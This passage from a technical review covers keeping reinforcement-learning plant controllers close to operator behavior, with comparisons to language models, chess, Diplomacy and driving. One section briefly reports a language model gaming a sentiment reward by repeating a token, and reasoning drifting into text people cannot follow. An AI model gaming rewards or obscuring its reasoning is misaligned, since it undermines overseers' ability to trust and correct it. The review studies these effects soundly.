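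Hein and colleagues expect industrial experts to accept readable policies more easily, but they base this on their own experience and didn't test it. None of these experiments asked people to predict a controller's move. Until one does, it seems sensible to look at a rule's inputs as well as its length. Operators know the tariff in advance and can estimate when the tank will be full, so they can apply the tank rule hours ahead. A rule of the same length that depends on the rate of change of a noisy flow reading would be just as easy to read, but operators could apply it only when the controller does.

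## Offline experiments that hold a controller close to recorded operator behavior

A controller with a readable form can still run the plant in a way that no operator would, because training chooses its gains and thresholds. To keep the controller closer to operator behavior, engineers can train a model to copy the operators' moves recorded in the plant's historian, then train a controller that improves on the copy without departing far from it. This approach uses offline reinforcement learning, which looks for a better policy in recorded data without trying any moves on the plant.

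### From the historian to a clone of the operators

*Machine Learning for Industrial Processes* (2021), a US patent application whose main example is fuel injection in a blast furnace, describes how to turn plant history into training examples. Each example contains the state of the process at a decision time, the action the operator took, the state that followed, and a reward based on a measure such as metal quality. Decision times can be set at regular intervals, such as every five minutes or every week, or triggered by events such as a quality test. Engineers sort continuous set points into bins (in one example, up to 58, from 58 to 62, and above 62) or record only whether the operator raised, lowered or kept the set point. Two set points with three bins each give nine possible actions.

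The hard part is pairing each action with the state that prompted it. Suppose the data historian stores a snapshot every five minutes and an operator lowers the chilled-water set point at 10:02. The 10:00 snapshot shows roughly what the operator saw. A model trained to match the action to the 10:05 snapshot would fit the record very well but be useless as a controller, because that snapshot already includes the new set point and its first effects. The model would be trained to lower the set point whenever it has just gone down.

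A single snapshot of the readings may also give a controller too little information, since operators remember the last hour and equipment responds with a delay. In the Industrial Benchmark, the simulation Hein and colleagues used to test their formulas, a controller receives only six of the 20 state variables. Swazinna and colleagues therefore used the last 30 readings of each of those six as the state, 180 numbers in all.

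Behavior cloning trains a policy $c(s)$ to copy the operators' recorded actions, usually by minimizing the average of $(a_t - c(s_t))^2$. This training ignores the reward, so it does not distinguish the operators' good actions from their mistakes.

### Two reasons to stay close to the record

To improve on the clone, training has to estimate the results of moves that operators didn't make. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) explain in *HOFLON* that this tends to go wrong because training favors the move with the highest estimated value, but the estimates are least reliable for moves missing from the record. As a result, training often selects a move whose value the model has overestimated.

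Suppose ten moves are all really worth 10. The model's estimates are within 0.1 for the three moves that operators use, but off by up to 3 in either direction for the other seven. It will probably rate one of those seven at about 12, so the controller will choose that move. Trying the move would soon reveal the error, but the controller can't do that during offline training.

Most offline methods therefore penalize or otherwise avoid departures from recorded behavior, to keep the controller where the estimates are accurate. The same penalty should also make the controller recognizable to operators, because it will do roughly what they did.

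Keeping a controller away from untested moves and keeping it recognizable to operators can call for different penalties. If engineers spend two weeks stepping every set point up and down to test the plant, the record will contain plenty of data on moves that no operator would choose. The estimates for those moves become reliable, so a penalty meant only to avoid untested moves could shrink. The controller would then become less recognizable, because recognizability depends on how common a move is among operators, regardless of how much data there is about it.

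### LION and its adjustable penalty

Swazinna and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, had both uses in mind when they designed LION (Learning in Interactive Offline Environments). It lets the operator adjust the penalty while the controller is running. Training has four steps:

1. Train a clone $c(s)$ on the recorded actions.
2. Train four neural networks to predict how the plant responds to each move and what reward follows.
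3. Start simulated runs from recorded states and let the new policy control them, crediting it at each step with the lowest of the four predicted rewards, $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$.
4. Adjust the policy to increase

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[\lambda\, \hat r(s_t,a_t) - (1-\lambda)\,(c(s_t)-a_t)^2\big]$$

Training optimizes only closeness to the clone at $\lambda = 0$ and only the predicted reward at $\lambda = 1$. The policy receives $\lambda$ as an input, and training draws a new value for each run, so a single network learns the whole range. About three quarters of the draws fall within 0.05 of 0 or 1, because the policy reproduced these extremes poorly when all values were equally likely.

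At $\lambda = 0$, Swazinna and colleagues also had to penalize departures from the recorded actions themselves. Without this penalty, the policy followed the clone in simulation but reached states absent from the record, where imitating the clone no longer meant acting like the original controller.

The operator starts at $\lambda = 0$, checks that the controller reproduces the familiar behavior, and then raises $\lambda$ in small steps. If performance drops or the behavior becomes uncomfortable, the operator immediately returns to the previous setting, without retraining.

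You can't tell from $\lambda$ alone how far the controller has moved from the clone, though. With any squared penalty, the controller moves a set point further toward its best value when the reward is more sensitive to that set point, so the same small increase in $\lambda$ could change one set point a lot and barely move another.

In a two-dimensional test world, the recorded policy headed for whichever of two points was nearer, while the highest reward lay at a third point. As $\lambda$ rose, the new policy first stopped going to the point farther from the reward, then gradually shifted its destination toward the third point. At $\lambda = 1$ it went straight there, because the data were good enough to make the predictions accurate everywhere.

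### Results on the Industrial Benchmark

The main test used 16 sets of recorded data from the Industrial Benchmark, each with 100,000 steps. Fifteen came from three policies, called bad, mediocre and optimized, with between 0% and 80% random actions mixed in, and the last contained only random actions. At its best setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 sets and came close on the other three. The comparison favors LION somewhat, because Swazinna and colleagues chose its best setting after testing the whole range on the benchmark itself, while the rival methods ran only at their standard settings.

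They also calculated what would happen if a cautious user raised $\lambda$ by 0.05 at a time and stopped at the first drop in performance. The table shows the resulting returns; values closer to zero are better. MOPO is an earlier offline method that requires training a separate policy for each penalty weight, and RvS trains a policy to aim for whatever return the user requests.

| Recorded policy | Random actions | Final $\lambda$ | LION | MOPO | RvS |
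|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre | 0% | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Optimized | 60% | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

When the recorded policy was bad and the data were varied, the user never had a reason to stop moving the controller further from the recorded behavior. Only a small departure helped when the recorded policy always acted the same way, presumably because the predictions soon became unreliable.

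The distance from the recorded policy grew steadily with $\lambda$, which may be the most useful result for operators. Policies trained separately with MOPO often behaved very differently after a small change in the penalty. With LION, the behavior at one setting is a reasonable guide to the behavior at the next.

No operators supplied the data or used the controller. The bad and mediocre policies were fixed rules that drove three settings toward a constant value, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning stood in for the expert. Adjusting $\lambda$ is also easier on the benchmark than in a real plant, because the benchmark can repeat the same conditions at each value. If a cooling plant uses 3% less energy on Tuesday than on Monday, the reason may be $\lambda$ or the weather, and finding out which could take weeks. An operator coming on shift would also have to know what value of $\lambda$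 the last crew left, since the controller responds differently to the same readings at 0.2 and at 0.6.

A later version, AutoLION, adjusts $\lambda$ automatically for users who look after many systems at once. In *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023) compared seven ways of doing this on the same 16 data sets and three from simulated robots. Stopping at the first drop in performance gave the lowest final returns. Another rule kept raising $\lambda$ until performance fell below that of the original policy, then returned to the best setting found. It almost never did worse than the original policy during the search, and its final returns were close to the best of any method. When only a few trials were possible, a method that chose all its test settings in advance did best.

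All four measures in that comparison concern return rather than familiarity. One of the seven methods starts at $\lambda = 1$, so operators would see the least familiar behavior first. AutoLION still uses the penalty to find good performance but removes the gradual release that might have helped operators get used to the controller.

### Start-ups and grade changes

Start-ups and changes of product grade are natural cases for learning from operators because, according to HOFLON, a few experts have long run them by hand and many of those experts are retiring. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a polymerization reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*. The controller adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every half hour, and too much heat can set off a runaway reaction. For each of three tasks, they recorded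 100 runs of 100 hours each under PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) with randomly chosen gains.

The experiments used a behavior clone and a policy trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL). During training, IQL evaluates only recorded moves. It imitates these moves but gives exponentially more weight to those that turned out better than usual for their state, so it can combine the good parts of different runs.

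They then corrected each policy's moves while it ran. A neural network predicted the tracking error that would follow each proposed move, and the controller shifted the move slightly in the direction that lowered the prediction. The network's structure made the predicted error convex in the move, so a correction could not lead toward a false minimum. An ordinary network predicted the errors more accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 compared with 0.73, but its corrections worked less well. The two networks often recommended moving the coolant in opposite directions.

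In the results below, 0 is the worst recorded run for each task and 100 is the best.

| Task | Recorded runs | Clone | Clone with correction | IQL | IQL with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Grade change, hotter | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Grade change, cooler | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Mean of the three | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

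The clone's 4.7 is far below the 41.4 average of the runs it copied on the same task. Durkin and colleagues attribute this gap to the many slow runs in the record. The corrected clone is probably the most interesting design for operators, because it starts with a familiar move and changes it by an amount that engineers can limit through the step size. Engineers would still need to check how recognizable the result is, which the study did not measure.

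HOFLON drops the separate policy. At each step, a numerical solver looks for the move that maximizes

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\|a-a_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

The first term is the estimated long-run reward, and the last is move suppression. The middle term, $\phi$, comes from a network that compresses each combination of state and move into four numbers and then rebuilds it. The rebuilding error is larger for combinations unlike those in the record, so it measures how unusual a combination is.

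In 100 simulated start-ups of a similar reactor, HOFLON's average reward was 13,044, compared with 10,583 for IQL and 10,135 for the recorded runs. In a second test, HOFLON moved a simulated paper machine from a grade of 64 grams per square meter to one of 102. Ash and moisture stayed closer to their targets than under the other controllers, but the weight of the paper strayed a little further. Durkin and colleagues think IQL scored lower because it stayed too close to the recorded data and missed slightly unusual actions that would have brought higher rewards.

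These improvements are weak evidence that operators would recognize the controller's behavior. PI controllers produced every recorded run in both studies, so neither study tested whether the method can capture an expert's skill. The 100 controllers also had quite different gains, and $\phi$ counts a combination as familiar if it resembles any sizable part of the record, including the clumsy runs. Many combinations that $\phi$ counts as familiar could therefore seem odd to an operator used to one way of starting the reactor.

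### Tuning from an expert's preferences

An expert can also judge behavior that nobody has performed. At TU Dortmund, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, worked with a simulated batch reactor in which microorganisms produce penicillin. They began with a neural network that imitated an MPC controller imperfectly. A process expert then compared pairs of ten-minute stretches of operation and marked the better one. A reward model learned to agree with the choices, using the formula

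$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it gives to the two stretches. If they are 3 and 2, for example, the expert should prefer the first 73% of the time.

The final set had 2,133 preferences. Gerold and colleagues noticed patterns in the expert's choices, such as always rejecting a stretch with too much biomass when the other stayed within the limit, and had a program label those cases. The expert decided the harder ones, such as whether to accept less penicillin now in exchange for more biomass, which would produce penicillin faster later.

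They tuned the network with three different rewards and trained 25 controllers with each. The best controller had an average return of 106.8 with the preference reward, 108.9 with a conventional hand-written reward, and 110.1 with a combination of the two. The untuned network averaged 96.4 and the original MPC 116.2. The untuned network broke the biomass limit three times in the tests, while the best tuned controllers never did. The differences among the three rewards are small and depend on which controllers one compares. For example, the third-best controller did better with the preference reward (103.5) than with the combination (100.9).

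The study shows that an expert's judgments can replace most of a hand-written reward, at least in a small simulated process. But none of the three rewards penalized departures from the starting controller, and an expert may approve of a move without having expected it. Engineers could use the same procedure and formula to train for predictability by asking the expert which of two stretches looks more like what they would have expected.

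### Counting how often the agent and the operator agree

The blast-furnace patent application also includes a measure of agreement between the trained agent and the operators. Engineers divide plant history into fixed periods, such as weeks. For each period, they calculate how often the agent would have taken the same action as the operator, and they summarize a process measure such as quality. They then correlate the two across periods. If the plant ran better in periods when operators more often acted as the agent recommends, this counts as evidence for the agent.

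The correlation between agreement with operators and quality is weak evidence of the agent's performance, because it could appear even if the agent's advice were worthless. In a calm week, operators make routine moves that are easy to match, and quality is good anyway. In a week with equipment trouble, both agreement and quality fall.

The match rate itself is more useful here, as a simple measure of recognizability, but it can be misleading. Suppose an operator changes a set point six times in a day of 288 five-minute steps. An agent that never changes anything matches the operator 98% of the time. Counting only the steps at which the agent or the operator made a change would be more informative. The match rate also depends on the bins. With the temperature bins given above, 58.1 and 61.9 count as the same action, but 61.9 and 62.1 do not.

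Engineers also need a baseline for the rate. If two experienced operators would agree on 70% of such steps, an agent that matches either of them 70% of the time is about as recognizable as a colleague. The rate also covers only states that the operators' own actions led to. Once the agent runs the plant, its actions may lead to conditions where nobody knows what the operators would have done.

The application also describes action masks, whose stated purpose is to respect constraints but which could also make an agent more recognizable. A mask multiplies the agent's probability for each action by a number between 0 and 1. If the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the mask is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the products are 0.07, 0.16 and 0.01, so the agent takes the second action instead of the first. A mask based on how often operators chose each action would favor familiar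 actions much as a KL penalty does, without retraining.

### What the record leaves out

All of these methods assume that the record shows what operators do and roughly why. This assumption is easy to meet with the simulated data sets, but often not with real ones.

Crews have different habits, and the historian may not record who was on duty. Swazinna and colleagues mention this as a possible difficulty for cloning and say they did not encounter it, but their data contained only one policy at a time, plus random actions. If one crew mostly works nights, a clone trained without crew labels may associate that crew's habits with cool weather and reproduce them on a cool afternoon. Adding the crew as an input would help, especially if crews rotate. Engineers would then have to decide whether the controller should follow each crew in turn or a group model, a choice that also comes up in research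 on advice for air traffic controllers.

The record may also omit the reasons for a move. If an operator lowers a set point after a phone call about a contractor working on a pump, the move is recorded but the call is not. If this happens on one day in ten and the reduction is 2 °C, a clone trained on squared error learns to lower the set point by 0.2 °C every day. The reason can also be an estimate that the operator never writes down. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, point out that plants measure purity and viscosity only occasionally, from samples, and that operators estimate them from temperatures between measurements.

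Engineers can recover some of this information. On a real distillation column used for training operators, Kubosawa and colleagues had a learned agent adjust a simulator every five minutes until it matched the plant's readings. From about the third sample onward, the simulator's estimate of the feed purity was generally within 2% of the laboratory value. A clone that receives such an estimate has more of the information the operator was considering, but it still has no record of the phone call.

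Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers which reward would explain the recorded moves. Bloor and colleagues cite a study by Anandan and colleagues that did this for a crystallization process, but the expert in that study was an MPC program with a predefined objective.

Many recorded actions aren't the operators' own. The programmed sequence of operations also starts chillers and changes set points, and a clone trained on all the data will mostly copy that program. This may be acceptable, since operators know how the program behaves, but it won't show what they do when they take over. Engineers could keep only the periods in manual mode, if the historian records the mode. However, operators tend to switch to manual when something is wrong, so the remaining data would make emergency behavior look normal. Once a learned controller is running, the historian will record its actions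 too, and a new clone would copy them as if they were operator behavior unless someone had marked them.

### An average that no operator follows

Even a complete and accurate record can produce an unfamiliar clone. Suppose one crew keeps the condenser water at 22 °C and another keeps it at 26 °C in the same conditions, and each runs the plant half the time. The average squared distance from their choices is

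$$\tfrac12(a-22)^2+\tfrac12(a-26)^2=(a-24)^2+4$$

The clone therefore outputs 24 °C, which neither crew uses. The constant 4 has no effect on training, so the clone is the same as if both crews had always chosen 24 °C. With LION, 24 °C would be the output at $\lambda = 0$, where operators are supposed to find the behavior they know.

Averaging can also blur timing. If operators lower a set point by 2 °C in one step, at a time that varies from day to day between ten o'clock and noon, a clone that relies on the time of day will lower it by about 0.08 °C every five minutes for two hours. The polymerization clone was also smoother and slower than the runs it copied, although Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the number of slow runs rather than to averaging itself.

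A clone that predicts probabilities for separate bins can avoid the problem, because it can give 22 °C and 26 °C a probability of about one half each and 24 °C almost none. The polymerization clone also predicted probabilities, but it used a single bell curve, which would peak at 24 °C if fitted to the two crews.

The penalty also has to account for both habits. Engineers could measure the distance to the nearest common habit, which is zero at 22 °C and at 26 °C but not in between. If the most efficient temperature is 21 °C, a controller that moves halfway there from the nearest habit settles at 21.5 °C, while one that starts from the 24 °C average settles at 22.5 °C. The 21.5 °C setting uses less energy and is only half a degree from one crew's habit, but it is further from what the crew used to 26 °C expects.

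## Evidence from language models, games and driving on staying close to a reference policy

The plant studies that kept a controller close to recorded behavior mostly used simulated plants, and control programs stood in for the operators. Researchers who train language models, game-playing programs and simulated cars use nearly the same penalty for departing from a reference policy, and several of them based that policy on the behavior of real people. Staying close to human behavior reduced performance in some of their experiments and improved it in others.

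### The same penalty in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate human writing and example answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they typically subtract a KL penalty from the reward during this last stage. The reference policy is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This is the same objective given earlier for a plant controller, so its optimum has the same form.

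The reward usually comes once, for the finished answer, but the penalty applies to every token:

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token and $h_t$ is the prompt and the text so far. If training has raised a token's probability from 50% to 90%, writing that token incurs a penalty of $0.59\beta$. If training has raised it from 1% to 50%, the penalty is $3.9\beta$. A small gain in reward can therefore make the model use its usual expressions more often, but it takes a large gain to make it adopt expressions it hardly ever used.

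| | Language model | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | Temperatures, flows, load, running machines |
| Move | The next token | A change to a set point or machine |
| Reference policy | The model before reinforcement learning | A model of recorded operator behavior |
| Reward | A score for the finished answer | Energy, cost or yield at each step |
| Observer | Someone who reads the text | An operator who may have to take over |

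The analogy between language models and plants is weakest for the reference policy. A language model's reference is a program, so developers can calculate the exact probability it gives any token. It also reflects a vast number of writers. A plant's reference is an estimate of what a few crews do, and there may be almost no data for the conditions that matter most.

The observers also have different needs, since an operator has to anticipate a controller's moves, while a reader only has to understand the text. An answer can be surprising as a whole even if every sentence in it is ordinary English. Evidence that a KL penalty keeps text readable is therefore only indirect evidence that it would make a controller's moves predictable.

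### Weakening or removing the penalty

According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), developers use the penalty to stabilize training, keep text fluent and limit the exploitation of errors in the reward. In a 2022 example of such exploitation, models learned to repeat a single token when a program that rated sentiment supplied the reward (Korbak and colleagues, cited in Sullivan and Koller, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, 2026).

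The penalty can also preserve faults in the reference. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* points out that, near the end of training with a KL penalty, making a model's bad outputs rarer usually lowers its average return. A controller held close to a clone of the operators would have the same trade-off with any mistakes the clone had learned.

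Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) drops it when training models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Such a model can move far from its starting point anyway, which in its developers' view makes the penalty unnecessary. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no reward model to exploit. This reasoning does not show how much the penalty would have reduced the reward. Others still use it, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls the penalty a common addition when a program checks the answers.

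Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep a model's written reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller prove that under such a reward a model's language can drift without limit while its expected reward never falls. Training on example texts puts a finite limit on the drift. In one of their examples, a small model solving a school math problem confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Similarly, a reward based only on energy does nothing to keep a plant controller's behavior familiar to operators.

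They also report that when the task required behavior that the starting model could not already produce, reinforcement learning caused more drift than training on examples did. Separate runs with the same starting model and data drifted in different ways. These results are a reason to doubt that a controller will stay familiar to operators by default, because engineers use reinforcement learning to find behavior that the operators' records don't contain.

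Restoring readability can reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller cite two examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese, and its developers found that penalizing this made its reasoning easier to read but worsened its results. In a 2025 study by Jose, removing the unreadable parts of models' reasoning considerably harmed performance, so the models were evidently using text that people couldn't follow.

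Sullivan and Koller go further and prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the model from human language, including the final answers, and their result depends on this choice. Suppose people answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has drifted by 2.1 nats through its answers alone, and one that is right 99.99% of the time by 4.9 nats, even if both write clear reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the proof doesn't show how much reward a model must give up in practice to stay readable.

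The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters for plants. In the earlier example with three moves, a controller that always makes the operators' usual move has a divergence of only 0.22 nats in the order used for training language models. In Sullivan and Koller's order, its divergence is infinite because it never makes the two rarer moves. Operators would find this controller very easy to predict, so Sullivan and Koller's order is a poor measure of surprise.

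### Predicting human moves in chess

In chess, researchers can compare a program's choices with millions of recorded human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that existing chess engines predict those moves poorly, and introduced Maia, a neural network trained by behavior cloning on human games to choose the move a player of a given skill would make. Maia doesn't search ahead. It matches over half of human moves, although players have more than 30 moves to choose from on average (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2024).

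Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined Maia with a search over possible continuations. One setting in the search works approximately like the weight of a KL penalty, and larger values keep the program closer to Maia. They tested the combination on the moves of players rated about 1900 on Lichess.

| Setting | Maia alone | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
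|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves matched | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

Some settings won more than 90% of games against Maia alone and still matched more human moves than it did. The improvement in matching was larger for stronger players, probably because they plan further ahead. Like Maia, a clone of plant operators has no foresight, so a little planning might bring it closer to what experienced operators do. The gain in matching is only about one move in a hundred, though. The comparison is also with Maia, so it doesn't show that a chess program plays better because it stays close to people.

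Later models predict human moves better. *Maia-2* (2024) outperformed the original at almost all combinations of the two players' skill levels, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement. In all this work a program predicts people, but an operator has to predict the controller, which may still be hard for any one person even if the controller resembles people.

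*Modeling the Centaur* also checked whether Maia stayed human-like when it and a much stronger engine shared the moves for one side, a setup that could lead to positions unlike those in Maia's training data. Maia kept most of the human biases examined, such as a preference for captures and checks, but not the human reluctance to retreat. Engineers would need to check a model trained to imitate operators in a similar way once a learned controller starts taking the plant into new conditions.

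### Diplomacy and the value of shared conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to each other. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and an order to support another player's attack has to match that attack exactly.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned only by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the full game, one DORA among six copies of an earlier program built on human data scored 11%, below the 14.3% that equal players would average. Two DORAs trained with different random seeds couldn't cooperate either, and each scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other.

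The two-player version has no allies, so the contrast suggests that DORA had learned effective conventions that nobody else shared. Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 29.1% of human orders. They built a different program that plans one turn ahead with a KL penalty for departing from a clone of human players. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this program predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it predicted human orders better than the same kind of planning without a penalty and scored about 5% more when playing against copies of the clone.

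The best test with people is a tournament reported in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They trained a program called Diplodocus by self-play with the penalty in place. The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games. In each game, six people played with one program, without knowing which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%, each over 50 games. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the advantage over DORA is clear. Three expert players who reviewed anonymized games all chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Nobody asked the players to predict the programs' moves.

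Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program whose networks first learned from human games and then trained without a penalty for departing from human play. The program moved away from human play as training went on. A controller that starts by imitating its operators and then trains without such a penalty would probably also become less familiar to them.

But Diplodocus hardly penalizes its own moves. When it plans, it gives the simulated players weights between 0.0001 and 0.1, and after the first turn it chooses its own move with the lowest. Scores run from 0 to 1, so at a weight of 0.1 a move that people make a tenth as often as their usual one must add 23 percentage points to the score before a player chooses the two equally often. At 0.0001 it needs to add only 0.02 points. (Diplodocus still chooses from candidates proposed by a network trained with the penalty, which should exclude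 most very strange moves.)

Another program in the tournament, BRBot, had learned the best response to a human clone with no penalty on its own moves. It averaged 23% against people, which was not statistically distinguishable from Diplodocus's result, but it did clearly worse in games among programs. The benefit of human data may therefore come more from knowing what people will do than from acting as they would.

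### Driving among recorded human drivers

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars by self-play in 200 recorded traffic scenes, rewarding them only for reaching their destinations. A KL penalty kept each car's policy close to an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of driving. In the training scenes, the penalty reduced the average displacement from the recorded paths from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of cars reaching their destinations fell by about one percentage point.

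They then placed one car at a time in 10,000 new scenes, where all the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

| How the car trained | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| Among recorded drivers, no penalty | 72% | 10% | 20% |
| Among recorded drivers, with penalty | 73% | 12% | 11% |

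The penalty nearly halved collisions after self-play. Training among recorded drivers also reduced collisions, even without the penalty, which again suggests that some of the benefit comes from experience of how people behave. Cars trained with the penalty left the road slightly more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute a similar rise in the training scenes to poor actions in the clone.

A much larger study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), used 20 billion steps of self-play. The car caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenes without a penalty, and in 0.7% with a penalty whose reference was a clone trained on 30 minutes of data. Using 30 hours of data brought no further improvement. The penalty also made collisions less severe, with the share involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour falling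 from 23% to 2%.

The penalty that produced these improvements also made trips take 68% longer, with an average of 64 steps to finish a scene compared with 38 without it. The success rate doesn't reflect this slowdown because both versions reached their destinations almost every time. The reward favored speed only slightly, through discounting. A plant study could miss a similar loss of performance if it reported only whether temperatures stayed within limits, but not the energy used.

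Thirty minutes of driving data is a small enough amount to be encouraging for plants with a good simulator. At ten moves a second, it contains 18,000 moves, and a controller that acts every five minutes would make that many in about two months. But two months of plant records cover only part of a year's weather, while the half hour of driving came from 200 different scenes.

Both driving studies have two limitations. The recorded vehicles couldn't react to the car under test, so the studies don't show how real drivers would have responded. The reference data came from the autonomous vehicle that carried the sensors, because its path was the most accurately measured, so calling what the clone learned "human driving" may be imprecise.

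### Whether the coordination benefit carries over to a plant

Staying close to human behavior improved results in Diplomacy and driving because success depended on what others did at the same moment. In Diplomacy, an attack fails if the supporting order doesn't match it, and on the road, a car that pulls out unexpectedly may be hit. A controller running a cooling plant alone has no partner whose actions it must match, and the plant's energy use at a given moment doesn't depend on whether the operator expected the tank to be filling. Familiar behavior may still protect the controller from errors in its own model.

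The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar behavior is closer when an operator takes over, because the operator has to work with the plant in the state the controller left it. Suppose unfamiliar behavior saves 2 dollars an hour and operators take over once every 30 days, so that it saves 1,440 dollars between takeovers. Familiar behavior is better overall only if it reduces the cost of each takeover, including lost production and damage, by more than that. Such a reduction may be rare in a chilled-water plant, but it seems quite plausible in a chemical plant where a badly handled takeover ruins a batch.

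In some plants the operator and the controller share the decisions, so the operator is a partner. If the crew starts and stops chillers by hand while the controller sets the water temperature, both may respond to the same rise in load. The operator might start a second chiller just as the controller lowers the set point, and the plant would then cool more than it needs to. Familiar moves would help here, as in Diplomacy, because each side could allow for the other's next move.

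Even so, the results for BRBot suggest that a controller could get part of this benefit by predicting the operators without imitating them. Engineers could interrupt training at random moments, let a clone of the crew run the simulated plant for a few hours, and count the results in the controller's reward. The controller would learn to avoid leaving the tank in conditions the crew handles badly. This could help the plant run better after a takeover, but it wouldn't necessarily make the controller's moves easier to predict.

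## Retraining studies and whether behavior survives a model update

Operators who watch a controller long enough can learn to anticipate it, even if its moves seemed strange at first. But engineers retrain controllers as equipment ages and new data come in, and the new version may act differently in familiar conditions. Engineers usually check average performance before a release, but that doesn't reveal these changes in behavior.

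### Why equally good policies act differently

A number called the seed fixes all the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights and the moves it tries. In the simulated hovering task in *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with the same seed produced identical policies, while five runs with different seeds produced five different policies, whose returns varied by about 7%. Keeping the old seed won't preserve a controller's behavior after retraining, though, because the same random choices then act on different data.

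Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, trained ten controllers for a simulated bedroom, changing only the random seed. Most reached a best reward between −2.25 and −2.3, and one reached only −2.51. The others generally learned to heat or cool the room before the comfort limits tightened, but their similar rewards don't show that they are interchangeable, because they may start at different times.

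Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared the behavior of policies trained with ten random seeds on each of 18 simulated tasks. The policies earned high returns but behaved very differently. When three of the policies controlled a running robot from the same starting position, one began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

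Near-ties are one reason for such differences. Suppose a controller estimates that filling the storage tank from eleven o'clock is worth $100.00 and filling it from one o'clock is worth $99.90. If retraining shifts each estimate by up to 20 cents, the controller may start two hours later. This barely affects the electricity bill but matters a lot to an operator. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), when the margin between two classes is small, a slight shift in the boundary between them can make a correct answer wrong.

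New data can also change which policy is best. If last summer was unusually hot, the retrained controller may have good reason to act differently at heavy loads. To separate this effect from chance, engineers can retrain several times on the old data, with a new seed each time, and measure how much the behavior changes. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one measure of behavior, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared.

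### Policy churn

A policy's preferred moves also change during a single training run, often without any improvement in performance. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this in programs learning to play Atari games. After a single update, the move with the highest estimated value changed in about 9% of states for one program and 6% for another. Changing the preferred move in 10% of states therefore takes about one update, whereas the median guess among over 50 practitioners they had asked was 1,000.

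Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the preferred move still changed in about 5% of states at each update. A version saved one update later could therefore act differently in those states and score just as well. The games studied have at most 18 actions, so the rate for a plant controller could be quite different.

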